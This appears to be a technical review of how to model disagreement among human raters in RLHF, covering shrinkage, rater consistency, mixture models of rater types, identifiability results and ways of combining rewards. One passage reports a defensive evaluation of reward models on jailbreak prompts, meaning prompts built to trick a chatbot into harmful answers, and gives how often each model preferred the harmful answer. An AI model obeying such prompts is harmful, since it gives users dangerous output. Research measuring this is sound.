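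Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on the 0–100 scores in PRISM. The method takes a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits a line for each rater that turns its output into that rater's scores:

$$\text{score} = a_j\, r + c_j + \text{noise}.$$

It then shrinks each rater's slope $a_j$ and offset $c_j$ towards the population mean. For 1,394 raters, the root mean squared error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with shrunken lines. Shrunken lines therefore reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line, and the reduction was still 7.6% when Raj trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones.

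Most of this gain came from the offsets, and shrinking those alone gave 7.5%. The method mainly learned that some people give higher scores than others. This won't help a team that collects comparisons, because a rater's offset cancels when they compare two answers. Positive slopes can't change which answer a rater is predicted to prefer either, and the method predicted 68.3% of preferences correctly with or without personal lines.

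Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the single line, while shrunken lines beat it from five. But at around three ratings, the shrunken lines did worse than the single line, which shrinkage is supposed to prevent. Personal lines also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends checking how shrinkage affects minority raters, since raters with the fewest ratings have their lines shrunk the most and may come disproportionately from under-represented groups.

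In PRISM, shrinking each rater's estimated offset towards the average for people of the same age or country, instead of the average for everyone, would have helped very little. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a clear relationship with raters' offsets, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

### Consistency or strength of feeling?

Many researchers model differences between raters with a personal β and a single shared reward:

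$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey that a single β per rater can be too restrictive, since β may also vary with the kind of prompt. The larger problem is interpreting β when raters also differ in how much they care.

Suppose that one rater prefers A 88% of the time and another prefers B 62% of the time. Their log-odds of choosing A are 2 and −0.5. These determine only the product of each rater's β and reward difference, so all of the following fit equally well:

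| Assumption | Reward differences (A minus B) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a β of 1 | 2 and −0.5 | A is better by 0.75 |
| Both care equally, but the second is less consistent | 1 and −1 | Tie |
| The second cares much more and is very inconsistent (β = 0.1) | 2 and −5 | B is better by 1.5 |

Having each rater judge the pair again won't separate β from the reward difference, because how often they contradict themselves also depends on the product of the two. Averaging rewards across raters therefore still requires an assumption about their scales. Fitting a separate reward to each rater with β set to 1 makes such an assumption, namely that the more consistent rater cares more.

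If everyone really does share one reward, the labels do reveal how the raters' βs compare with one another. Only the overall scale remains undetermined. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build on this. They predict β, which they call rationality, from a rater's characteristics $x$, such as age and education:

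$$\beta(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(x).$$

Here $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of the characteristics, and γ is a list of weights to estimate. The function $\psi_0$ has no weight of its own, because if it did, the model could double all the weights and halve the reward without changing any prediction. Fixing its coefficient at 1 rules this out, provided that $\psi_0$ isn't a combination of the other characteristics. The fixed coefficient is a convention for setting the scale, and the labels contain no evidence for it.

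The theory also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, which in practice come from the last layer of a pretrained language model. The raters and the answers both have to vary enough, the estimates of γ and the reward can't depend too strongly on each other, and the fitting has to start reasonably close to the true parameter values. In simulations that met the theory's assumptions, the 95% confidence intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time.

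They then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons, which they constructed from the scores of PRISM's 1,500 raters. Estimated rationality rose with age, with coefficients of 0.19 for ages 35–44 and 0.28 for ages 55–64. It was also higher for people somewhat familiar with language models (0.20), and barely higher for fluent English speakers (0.01). None of the intervals for these coefficients included zero, but they are probably too narrow, because the method treats the comparisons as independent even though each rater supplied about 28 on average, all with the same age and education.

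The data also don't justify calling β "rationality". The model has one reward for everyone, so it can only represent a difference in values as a difference in β. If older raters' labels were closer to the majority's taste, they would look more rational even if younger raters were just as careful. A group that consistently wanted the opposite of the majority would get a negative β, which Liu, Lu and Sun interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. Repeated judgments would help distinguish different values from carelessness, because a careful minority would agree with itself much more often than a careless one.

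The researchers also used their uncertainty estimates to choose among sampled answers. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model gave better scores when they chose the answer with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimated reward. This supports being cautious about uncertain rewards, but it doesn't test whether β should vary between raters, since both selection methods used the same fitted model.

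The alternative is to let the reward itself vary between raters. Some of the personalised models in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey give each rater different weights on the features of an answer. These models can represent real differences in values, but they need more labels per rater, and they will just as readily represent a rater's biases as if they were values.

### Does "helpful" mean the same to everyone?

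Raters can also differ because they interpret the same question differently. Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way in every group, so that people with the same underlying attitude give the same responses. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement looks like a difference in preferences, but they might agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

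Repeated items can't detect this, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical methods such as differential item functioning. That last method matches people from different groups on their responses to most items, then looks for items on which the matched people still differ.

A team could adapt the idea by asking three questions about each pair: which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, and which is more helpful. Suppose two groups of raters agree on the first two questions, but their log-odds for "helpful" are

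$$\text{Group 1: } 1.0 \times \text{informative} + 0.2 \times \text{supportive}$$

$$\text{Group 2: } 0.2 \times \text{informative} + 1.0 \times \text{supportive},$$

where each term is the difference between the answers. If A is more informative by 1 and B is more supportive by 1, Group 1 chooses A 69% of the time and Group 2 chooses it 31% of the time. The pool splits evenly and seems indifferent.

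The weights show that "helpful" isn't invariant, but not why. Group 2 may read the word differently, or may think that support is what people asking these questions need most. The team could define "helpful" explicitly for a random half of the labels. If both groups choose A about 69% of the time with the definition, they can evidently apply the same criterion, and the original wording allowed different ones. That wouldn't show that the definition is right, because Group 2 may have stopped reporting what it values, as may happen when a team trains raters to ignore length.

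### How common is each decision rule?

Some differences between raters can't be expressed as parameter values. For example, one rater may compare the full answers while another reads only the first paragraphs. The simplest way to choose between two such rules is to add up the evidence for each over all raters. This method, called a fixed-effects comparison, assumes that everybody uses the same rule, and a few unusual raters can decide its result.

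Suppose the full-reading rule fits 18 of 20 raters slightly better than the first-paragraph rule does, by 1 unit of log evidence each. (A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the labels, averaged over plausible parameter values.) The first-paragraph rule fits the other two better by 12 units each. The totals favour the first-paragraph rule by 24 to 18, or odds of about 400 to 1, even though that rule describes only two raters well.

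Random-effects model selection instead assumes that each rater uses one of the rules and estimates how common each rule is. If $L_{jk}$ is the log evidence for rule $k$ from rater $j$ and $f_k$ is the share of raters who use the rule, the probability that rater $j$ uses it is

$$g_{jk} = \frac{f_k\, e^{L_{jk}}}{\sum_l f_l\, e^{L_{jl}}}.$$

The share $f_k$ is in turn the average of $g_{jk}$ over raters, so the program alternates between updating the two until they stop changing. In the example, the estimated share of full readers is 84%. The two unusual raters can't count for more than two people, however strong their evidence. Software such as *dynConfiR* can do the calculation from each rater's BIC, which approximates the evidence.

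*Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* (Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2019) combines this with hierarchical parameters. Each person affects a rule's population distribution in proportion to the probability that they use that rule. Without this weighting, the first-paragraph readers would distort the estimated β of the full readers, which would make it harder to tell who uses which rule.

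They tested the method on 40 simulated learners, 10 with a single learning rate and 30 with separate rates for good and bad surprises. The combined method assigned the right model to 95% of the learners. A version that fitted each learner separately chose the wrong model as the more common one in 75% of simulations, because it penalised the extra learning rate 40 times, once for each learner. The combined method's advantage was greater when each learner made fewer choices, which is encouraging for preference data. However, the simulated learners had normally distributed parameters and used one of the two models, as the method assumes, whereas real raters might use neither model or switch between them.

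The exceedance probability from these methods is the probability that a given rule is more common than any other. With enough raters, it can be near 100% when only 55% of them use the rule, so a team should report the estimated shares as well. The estimated shares can also mislead when two accounts have the same evidence for every rater, as the accounts of length as a value and length as a bias do. With an even prior, the methods then estimate that each account describes half the raters, which only repeats the prior and doesn't mean that half of them are biased.

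A protected version of the exceedance probability allows for the chance that the rules are equally common. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* gives the formula

$$\tilde\varphi_k = (1 - \mathrm{BOR})\,\varphi_k + \frac{\mathrm{BOR}}{K},$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the ordinary exceedance probability, $K$ is the number of rules and BOR is the probability that they are all equally common. With two rules, an exceedance probability of 97% and a BOR of 40%, the protected figure is 78%.

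Researchers disagree about how many people these comparisons need. The commentary *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* describes Piray's argument that many studies are too small and that fixed-effects comparisons can have extremely high false-positive rates. It counters that some of Piray's assumptions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. A team can largely avoid the dispute by running model recovery with its own number of raters and labels, using simulated populations in which raters follow different rules.

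These methods work best when raters' parameters vary smoothly within each rule. If the values fall into a few distinct clusters, the team needs a mixture model, which the next section covers.

### Which differences count as error?

A well-fitted hierarchical model can show that a rater differs from the others, but not whether the reward should reflect the difference. Position bias and random clicking are errors on any reasonable view. Differences in values are harder to judge, because the answer depends on why the team asked people.

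*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

Suppose that ten raters judge whether a chatbot may quote an offensive word from a song, and one of them objects. The objection means something different in each role:

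| Role of the raters | What the objection may show | What to do with the dissenting rater | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The rater misunderstands what the designers want | Compare with the designers' own labels, and remove the rater if they often differ | The designers' verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | The rater is wrong, or knows something the others don't | Check their expertise | Usually a single verdict |
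| Evidence about a community's preferences | Perhaps a tenth of the community objects | Keep them | The 90–10 split |
| Authority | One representative votes against | Keep them, even if they lose the vote | The result of a fair voting rule |

The raters' role also determines which validation checks make sense. High agreement is a good sign if the raters are extending the designers' judgment or reporting facts. If they represent a divided community, high agreement may only mean that the team has removed the people who disagree.

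OpenAI's 2022 work is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters using 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff. Anthropic researchers that year let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence. Anthropic's pool could therefore have included raters whom OpenAI would have rejected for an unusual view of harm.

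Many instructions don't tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often agree so little. If so, clearer questions, such as whether *most people* would find an answer offensive, would remove some of the disagreement that a hierarchical model attributes to differences in values.

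Some combinations of roles are incoherent. A company can't claim that representative raters decided how its chatbot behaves if it removed those who disagreed with its designers, because the raters' authority came from their independence. Coyne warns that such a claim can also shift responsibility away from the designers, who made the decision.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different qualities of an answer. Raters might provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct and about what a community finds offensive, extend the designers' judgment on tone, and have authority over whether the chatbot takes a side in political controversies. The team then has to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that a single pipeline also weights the qualities implicitly, and that the same three roles apply to the decision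 about weights.

In a model with one shared reward and a separate consistency parameter β for each rater, a label on a close pair contributes information in proportion to β², so a rater with twice the β has about four times the influence. This weighting is sensible if raters are reporting facts, because consistent raters are often better informed, unless they share a bias. It is hard to defend if raters are representatives with equal votes, especially if the model estimates β from age and education. When raters are representatives, the team should correct for position bias and random clicking, then combine their preferences using weights it has chosen openly.

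## Mixture models of rater types

A hierarchical model suits raters who vary smoothly around an average. Other pools may contain a few distinct groups, such as programmers who want only the code and beginners who want every step explained. A mixture model assumes that each rater belongs to one of $K$ types, that all raters of one type share a reward, and that the team doesn't know who belongs to which type. If type $k$ makes up a share $\omega_k$ of the raters, a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B with probability

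$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big).$$

Fang and colleagues note that these mixtures of Bradley–Terry models appeal to practitioners but are notoriously hard to analyse. Quite different sets of rater types can produce the same labels, and fitting can return types that don't exist. Before fitting a mixture, a team should check whether its raters persistently disagree, which Saravanan and colleagues treat as the more basic question.

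### Fitting the types

The usual method is expectation–maximisation (EM). It alternates in the same way as the comparison of decision rules in the previous section, but also refits each type's reward:

1. Choose starting values for each type's reward and share.
2. For each rater $i$, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from all of that rater's labels $j$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\omega_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(\text{chosen}_{ij}) - r_k(\text{rejected}_{ij})\big)}{\sum_l \omega_l \prod_j \sigma\big(r_l(\text{chosen}_{ij}) - r_l(\text{rejected}_{ij})\big)}.$$

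3. Refit each type's reward to everyone's labels, giving rater $i$'s labels a weight of $\gamma_{ik}$, and set $\omega_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

A mixture might have two equally common rater types, one that values only accuracy and one that also values length at 0.5 per unit. In the running example, where A is more accurate by 1 and B is longer by 3, the accuracy-only type chooses A 73% of the time and the other type 38%. A rater who chooses A on four of five such pairs has an 86% probability of belonging to the accuracy-only type. In step 3, that rater's labels count 0.86 towards the accuracy-only reward and 0.14 towards the other. If the rater had labelled only one pair and chosen A, the probability would be 66%.

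*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) combines EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without first fitting a separate reward model. The method, EM-DPO, produces one language model for each rater type.

If EM starts every type with the same reward, each rater's probabilities of belonging to the types equal the types' shares, refitting gives every type the same reward again, and the types never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues instead start from a rough clustering of the users. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to where it starts and may settle on a fit that isn't the best one, so a team should run it many times from different starting values and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

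The numbering of the types in those runs is arbitrary. One run might give type 1 a length weight of 1.2 and type 2 a weight of −0.4, while another finds the same types in the opposite order. Averaging the two runs would give both types a weight of 0.4, which fits neither type. This is called label switching, and the team avoids it by matching up the types before comparing or averaging. For the same reason, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), which studies mixtures for rankings as well as pairs, counts a mixture as identifiable if the data determine everything except the order of the types.

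### Different populations, identical labels

If half of a team's raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The difference could matter to the team, because the answer nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second.

| What the team collects | Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | Half B-A-C, half C-A-B |
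|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons | 50% on every pair | 50% on every pair |
| Two comparisons by the same rater | Those who pick A over B also pick B over C | Those who pick A over B pick C over B |
| Each rater's favourite of the three | A or C | B or C |
| Full rankings | Both types directly | Both types directly |

Noise weakens these patterns but doesn't remove them. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with one-point gaps between neighbouring answers, the comparisons still split evenly in both populations. But the share of raters who prefer A to B and B to C, or B to A and C to B, is 61% in the first population and 32% in the second.

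Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per rater can't identify how preferences vary, even with infinitely many raters. Their proof uses two populations. In each, half the raters have one reward and the other half have its exact opposite. Whatever the reward, raters choose each option in a pair half the time overall, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two populations.

Such exact cancellation is rare, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that anonymous comparisons identify almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry types, provided that there are at least five answers and raters compare every pair of them. Counting equations suggests why the number is five. With $n$ answers, the labels supply $n(n-1)/2$ win rates, while two types have $2(n-1)$ reward differences and one share to estimate:

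| Answers | Win rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to confirm that one specific mixture over five answers has a unique solution, apart from swapping the types. A result from algebraic geometry extends this to all mixtures except a set with zero volume, which a mixture picked at random has zero probability of falling into. They call this generic identifiability. They prove it only for two types, though they expect the method to work for more.

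The theorem is of limited use for RLHF because raters often see only two answers to a prompt, which gives one win rate from which to estimate three unknowns. A reward that depends on features shared across prompts would add constraints, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Types that nearly mirror each other are also very hard to detect in practice. If 55% of raters give five answers rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other 45% give them roughly the reverse, a single set of rewards can match the win rate on every pair to within about 1.5 percentage points. The team would need around 60,000 anonymous labels for an 80% chance of noticing that one set of rewards isn't enough. It would need fewer than 200 raters for the same chance of noticing that raters differ, if each rater judged one pair of neighbouring answers twice without remembering their first choice.

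Another solution is to ask each rater to pick a favourite from three answers. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they allow the weights to follow almost any distribution, with or without distinct types. Citing a 2012 theorem from econometrics, they show that one choice among three answers per rater identifies the whole distribution. The result requires that the features vary freely in every direction, that raters' weights are unrelated to which answers they see, and that very extreme weights are sufficiently rare. Many varied comparisons per rater would also work, but the number needed from each rater grows with the number of features, which can run into the thousands for a reward network.

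Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that without information about raters, no method can reliably rank answers by their average reward across types, even though this requires less than recovering the full set of types. The earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority shows why, since its labels are the same as if everyone slightly preferred A, even though B has the higher average reward.

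They also prove that standard estimators can't consistently estimate how much the reward difference varies across types from anonymous labels. Two labels by the same rater on the same pair are enough for an approximate answer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward difference}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\sigma'(\overline{\Delta r})^2}.$$

Here $p$ is a rater's personal probability of choosing A. The numerator is a quarter of the persistent disagreement measured from repeated judgments, and the denominator is the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference. If persistent disagreement is 0.30, as in the earlier example, and A wins 72% of the labels, the reward difference has a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points across raters.

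These results may seem to contradict one another, but they make different assumptions:

| Work | Labels | Raters | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Anonymous, on every pair of five or more answers | Exactly two Bradley–Terry types | Both types, except in rare special cases |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One comparison per rater | Any distribution of weights | Not the distribution |
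| Chidambaram and colleagues | One favourite of three per rater | Almost any distribution of weights | The whole distribution |
| Shirali and colleagues | Anonymous comparisons | Two or more types | Not the ranking by average reward |
| Shirali and colleagues | Two comparisons per rater | Two or more types | Roughly how much rewards vary |

Finding populations that no method can tell apart is enough to prove a general impossibility result. Zhang and colleagues exclude such populations, including the equal mirrored types, as special cases. Shirali and colleagues accept that extra assumptions might make types identifiable from anonymous data. A team that records rater identifiers and collects several labels from each person can rely less on those assumptions.

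### What a single reward learns when types are hidden

Many teams ignore types and fit one reward to the pooled labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what that reward represents. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. If raters see every pair equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, then with unlimited labels its reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another answer:

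$$\mathrm{BC}(A) = \text{average over answers } B \text{ of } P(A \succ B).$$

The name comes from a voting rule that also rewards candidates for each rival they beat. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students badly need the information, but they are a minority, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

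The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than the average reward does. That hurts the poorer students in this example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also prove that the two rankings can differ even when, for every pair of answers, a majority prefers the one with the higher average reward. The rankings agree if the hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every answer.

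Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for raters who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for raters who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for raters who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

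The medium summary comes first by Borda count and last by average reward. Its Borda lead is tiny, so the main problem is that the fitted reward scores the three lengths almost equally. With τ = 0.1 and a starting model that produces each length equally often, a policy trained on the average reward would write medium summaries 2% of the time, compared with 36% for a policy trained on the fitted reward.

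The ranking also depends on which answers the raters see, as it does for other departures from the Bradley–Terry model. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of one mediocre answer in the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers comes first. They tested for this effect on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from the responses of different political groups. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136.

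Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset of real human labels published by Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 4%, and the combined model on 25%.

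They then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the hidden context without seeing which question each rater had answered. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the failure rate on jailbreaks to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

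This method is useful for finding answers that rater types may disagree about, but it doesn't identify the types. It counts ordinary noise as hidden context. It also treats the rewards of the two answers in a pair as independent, so it can't represent a rater who consistently favours long answers.

### Types that don't exist

A mixture with enough types can fit almost any variation between raters, so a good fit is weak evidence that the types are real. For example, raters' weights on length might follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with no separate groups. Two equally common types with weights of 0 and 1 have the same mean and standard deviation. A team that fitted those two types might wrongly conclude that half its raters don't care about length and the other half care a great deal.

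With more data, a third type improves the fit. The three-type mixture that best matches the bell curve's shape has 67% of raters at 0.5, 17% at −0.37 and 17% at 1.37. No group is indifferent to length any more, and the group at −0.37 dislikes it. The number of types keeps growing with the data because each set of types only roughly approximates the curve.

Confident assignments don't prove that types exist either. A rater with a true weight of 0.7 belongs to neither of the first two types. When two equally accurate answers differ in length by 2, this rater chooses the longer one 80% of the time, compared with 50% and 88% for the two types. After 20 such labels, step 2 of EM would typically give this rater a 97% probability of having a weight of 1.

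Differences in consistency can produce false types too. The careful and erratic raters in the previous section shared one reward, with β at 3 and 0.3. A mixture that gives each type its own reward would return two types, one with reward differences ten times as large as the other's. The team can check for this by plotting one type's rewards against the other's, and should try a smaller model with one shared reward and two values of β if the points lie on a straight line. As before, the team can't tell from the labels whether the second group is less consistent or just cares less. Raters who click at random also form a type, whose rewards are all nearly equal.

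The number of types is therefore chosen partly for convenience. The usual justification for AIC and BIC, two common guides, does not hold here, because a surplus type with a share of zero can have any reward without affecting the fit. For a fairer test, the team can generate labels from its fitted two-type model, fit both two and three types to them, and repeat this to see how much a third type improves the fit when only two exist. If the improvement on the real labels is no larger than in the simulations, the team has no evidence for a third type.

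### Checking the types

In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran several useful checks on a mixture model of drivers rather than raters. Participants chose between a route that always took 5 minutes and one that took either 2 or 7 minutes, ten times in a driving simulator and ten times in an online questionnaire. After removing people who always chose the same route, the researchers had data from 83 of the 103 participants. Each class in the model had its own route preferences, consistency and speed of learning from past trips.

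| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 18 | −870.2 | 1,776 | 1,820 |
| Three classes | 30 | −803.5 | 1,667 | 1,740 |
| Four classes | 42 | −786.2 | 1,656 | 1,758 |
| Three classes, no learning | 18 | −848.0 | 1,732 | 1,776 |

Three classes score best on BIC and four score best on AIC. The researchers preferred three and set BIC's $n$ to the number of people. If they had used the 1,660 choices instead, three classes would still have scored better on BIC than two or four, so the number of classes is fairly secure by BIC. But the learning model's 36-point lead over the version without learning would have shrunk to almost nothing, so the evidence that people learned from their trips depends on how $n$ is set.

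The researchers refitted the three-class model from 15 random starting points and matched the classes across fits. The parameters governing learning and choice differed by no more than 6%, which is reassuring. They also report that every log-likelihood was within 1.85% of the original, but this percentage is misleading because the best and worst runs differed by 16 units, nearly as much as the 17 units gained by adding a fourth class. A team that fitted each model only once could easily choose the wrong number of types.

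The parameter-recovery test used 100 simulated datasets with the same design. Estimated learning rates had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the true ones. Correlations were lower, at 0.68 to 0.85, for the parameters linking class membership to characteristics such as age and income. But all the simulated datasets had two classes, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can recover the three classes found in the real data. A team should simulate data with the number of types it plans to report, using their fitted sizes and rewards, and also check how many simulated raters the model assigns to the right type.

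One result suggests that the classes partly reflect how the study was run, not just differences between people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to start with either the simulator or the questionnaire, yet this order strongly predicted class membership. Random assignment can't depend on personality, so the order must have influenced how people chose. Rater types could likewise reflect which batch of prompts people received or which version of the instructions they read. Teams should check for this before describing a type as a group with its own values.

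Sfeir and colleagues acknowledge that their internal checks cannot replace an independent sample, and they leave a comparison with continuous variation to future work. Both tests are feasible with preference labels. A team can refit its mixture to random resamples of its raters and see whether people who shared a type still do. If the boundary between two types divides a continuous distribution, raters near it will keep switching types between resamples.

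Predicting each rater's later labels is a stronger test. The team fits the mixture to everyone's earlier labels, uses those labels to estimate each rater's type probabilities, and scores the predictions for the later ones. It should also score predictions from a single reward and from a hierarchical model. In the bell-curve example, a rater with a length weight of 0.5 has a 73% chance of choosing an answer that is longer by 2. Once the two-type model has confidently assigned this rater to a type, it predicts 50% or 88%, which gives a log loss of 0.69 or 0.66. Knowing the rater's own weight would give 0.58. A hierarchical model can approach 0.58 as labels accumulate, but the two-type model can't.

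If the types are real, the mixture should do better with few labels per rater, because it only has to infer each rater's type. When neither model is clearly better, the team can try a mixture that allows some variation within each type.

### From types to a policy

With several fitted rewards, a team can train a separate policy for each type or combine the rewards into one. Some ways of combining them depend on quantities that the labels don't determine. For example, suppose the team wants the answer whose lowest reward across types is as high as possible:

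| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Type 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Type 2 after adding 5 to both rewards | 4 | 5 |

With type 2's original rewards, the rule chooses B, because its minimum is 0 and A's is −1. After the addition, it chooses A, whose minimum is now 2. The choice changes even though adding a constant to both of type 2's rewards doesn't change any label. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and they recommend the average over raters.

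Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret across types. A type's regret is how much less reward it gets from the shared policy than from the policy trained for it, so the constants cancel. Both approaches must still assume that a point of reward means the same thing for every type.

They tested EM-DPO on two datasets with simulated raters. In one, each simulated person came from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan and answered 32 survey questions at random, with probabilities taken from real polling in that country. They scored each country with the fitted policy that suited it best. Accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for a single policy, but fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. The policies' margins in favour of the chosen answers grew much more, by 29% to 39%. Since accuracy hardly changed, the larger margins may mostly mean the policies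 had become more extreme.

The other dataset tested mirrored types directly. It had three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated person supplied only one label. The table shows accuracy for the opposite personalities:

| Method | First personality | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no types | 53.2% | 51.2% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% |
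| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% |

A third option helped, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO remained far from the accuracy possible with known types and more data. The benchmarks on both datasets were a single policy, a simpler clustering method and policies trained with known types. None allowed continuous variation, so a hierarchical model might have done as well.

If the team knows the types and can get a label from each of them on every pair, Shirali and colleagues offer a way to learn the average reward without fitting separate rewards. They keep only the labels on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of unanimity for A over unanimity for B are

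$$\prod_k \frac{\sigma(\Delta r_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta r_k)} = \exp\Big(\sum_k \Delta r_k\Big),$$

where $\Delta r_k$ is type $k$'s reward for A minus its reward for B. With equally common types, the log-odds are therefore $K$ times the average reward difference. For instance, if two types prefer A by 2 points and a third prefers B by 6, A wins 59% of the pooled labels even though B has the higher average. When all three agree, they choose B 88% of the time.

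However, these three types agree only 1.6% of the time, and the team must discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. They tested the idea on HH-RLHF answers, using labels from three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training, but the researchers had redrawn the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. With human raters, a team would have to pay for every discarded round.
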